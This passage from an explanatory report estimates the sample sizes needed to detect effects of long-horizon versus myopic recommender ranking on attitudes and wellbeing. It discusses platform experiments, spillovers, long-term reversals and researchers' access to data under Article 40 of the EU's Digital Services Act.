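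YouTube's SlateQ test also compared a long-horizon ranker with a myopic one, but reported only engagement. Kuaishou compared discount factors directly, but did so in a simulator.

Kuaishou's OneRec engineers tested the same model with and without RL on live users. With the broad score from their reward model, RL raised time in the app by 0.26% on the main app and 0.22% on the Lite version, and people watched slightly more videos. In another test that rewarded only viewing, RL raised time in the app by 0.49% but reduced the number of videos viewed by 3.69%. The choice of reward clearly mattered, but these tests compared RL with no RL, not a long horizon with a short one.

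### How many people the trial would need

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning that if an effect of a given size exists, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. With n people in each of two groups and scores measured in SDs, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n). To meet both standards, the true effect d must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

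n ≈ 16 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people.

| Effect, in SDs | People needed in each group | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 360 | Top of the X experiment's interval |
| 0.12 | 1,100 | The X experiment's estimate |
| 0.06 | 4,400 | Leaving Facebook, effect on emotional state |
| 0.04 | 10,000 | Bottom of the X experiment's interval |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | A sixth of the X experiment's estimate |

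Switching X's algorithm on had an estimated effect of 0.12 SD on political attitudes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Each group had about 600 people. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for traits such as earlier partisanship, and the interval is about as narrow as an unadjusted comparison with 1,100 people per group would have given.

That interval is still wide. At its lower end, the algorithm moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and at its upper end to about the 58th. The experiment is much better evidence that attitudes moved to the right than of how far they moved. If the true effect were 0.04, an experiment this precise would detect it only about one time in six, and the estimate in those cases would be at least 0.085, more than double the true effect. A team that sized a replication to detect the published 0.12 could then easily miss the effect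 and wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke.

The effect of the horizon is probably smaller than the effect of having a ranked feed at all. If it were 0.02 SD, the trial would need 80,000 people split between two groups. Measuring attitudes beforehand and adjusting for them would cut that number roughly in half if people's scores before and after had a correlation of 0.7. But dropout increases the number of people the trial must recruit. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, only about 22% of those who answered the first survey also answered the last. At that rate, getting 40,000 final answers would require about 180,000 people at the start.

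Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, so a small effect wouldn't be unusual.

Platforms can detect far smaller changes in use. Kuaishou's engineers count a 0.1% rise in time spent in the app as statistically significant. They tested OneRec for a week on 5% of the traffic of apps with 400 million daily users, or about 20 million people if traffic is spread evenly. By the formula above, a comparison of two groups of that size can detect an effect of 0.0009 SD. If the standard deviation of time spent in the app is about as large as the average, a 0.1% rise is 0.001 SD. The company could therefore detect a change in use one-twentieth the size of the change in attitudes that would take 80,000 survey answers to detect. It also records use automatically,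 while learning how users feel requires asking them.

A large platform could survey enough users to detect small effects on wellbeing. According to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.018 SD. This is fairly strong evidence that the new ranking had little effect on average wellbeing within six months, but Facebook had changed the ranking formula, not a training horizon.

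### Creators, friends and slow changes

Even a trial with 80,000 people would largely miss the effect Clementson describes, in which ranking changes what people post. If only 1% of users get the long-horizon version, creators still get nearly all their views from the other 99% and have little reason to adapt. Cunningham and colleagues note that the platforms' long-running experiments with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on creators or viewers' friends.

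Sharing between friends can also hide part of the effect. Someone in the long-horizon group might share an angry video with a friend in the myopic group, which would make the two groups more alike. Reductions in polarization can spread too. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which people who became less polarized went on to like and share less polarizing posts.

Researchers can assign whole cities or countries to each version, so that most friends and many local creators get the same one. This requires a larger sample because people in the same city resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. If researchers survey 1,000 people per city and 1% of the variation in attitudes lies between cities, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would then take 440,000 people in 440 cities for each version. Surveying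 fewer people in each city would reduce the total but require more cities. Creators with a national or worldwide audience would still respond to both versions.

Time is harder to account for because the effect of a ranking change can reverse. Cunningham and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users for whom the company removed some quality terms from the ranking, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active than others. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

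In both cases, a short test would have got the direction of the long-term effect wrong. These results concern use, but there is no reason to expect attitudes or habits to settle faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically run the tests that decide a launch for one or two weeks and keep holdout groups for six to twelve months. Neither would run long enough to measure all of a preference shift that took three years. By then the platform would probably have changed many other parts of its system, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that it can do so without telling outside researchers.

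### What researchers can get from the platforms

Independent researchers have lost some of their access to platform data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that X ended free academic access to its data interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections, such as those in Meta's American settlement, are working.

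The main new route to platform data is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40(12) covers publicly available data, such as posts. To qualify, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need to study systemic risks, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public, which could include how a platform trains its recommender and what its experiments found. For this data, researchers need approval from a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because most of the large platforms have their European base there.

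Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold. Under the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, these catalogues need not be exhaustive and should not limit what researchers request. A team could therefore request a discount factor or a reward function that no catalogue lists, although it would have to guess that the record exists. Researchers have also asked for data from the platforms' A/B tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

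This route has produced little so far. One team requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot on how such access should work. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). For example, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests.

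An EU official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests for platform data by May 2026 and none had obtained access. Regulators met the platforms that month to help get the first requests under way (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In mid-September, Bruns recorded that regulators had still not approved any application under Article 40(4). Applicants must belong to an academic institution, in Europe or elsewhere, have detailed plans for protecting the data, and apply separately for each platform.

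Article 40 lets researchers request data from a platform but not run experiments on it. If a request for data from a past A/B test were approved, researchers could learn which horizon each version used, who got which version and what they saw. The data would include evidence about wellbeing only if the company had asked users about it. The law addresses risks in the EU, so it may not cover tests on Americans, such as TikTok's holdout group.

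Researchers could try to fill the gap by running their own survey of European users and then asking the platform which version each consenting person had received. But if each version in a test went to 1% of users, they would need about four million responses to find 40,000 people in each group, whereas the platform could select those people directly.
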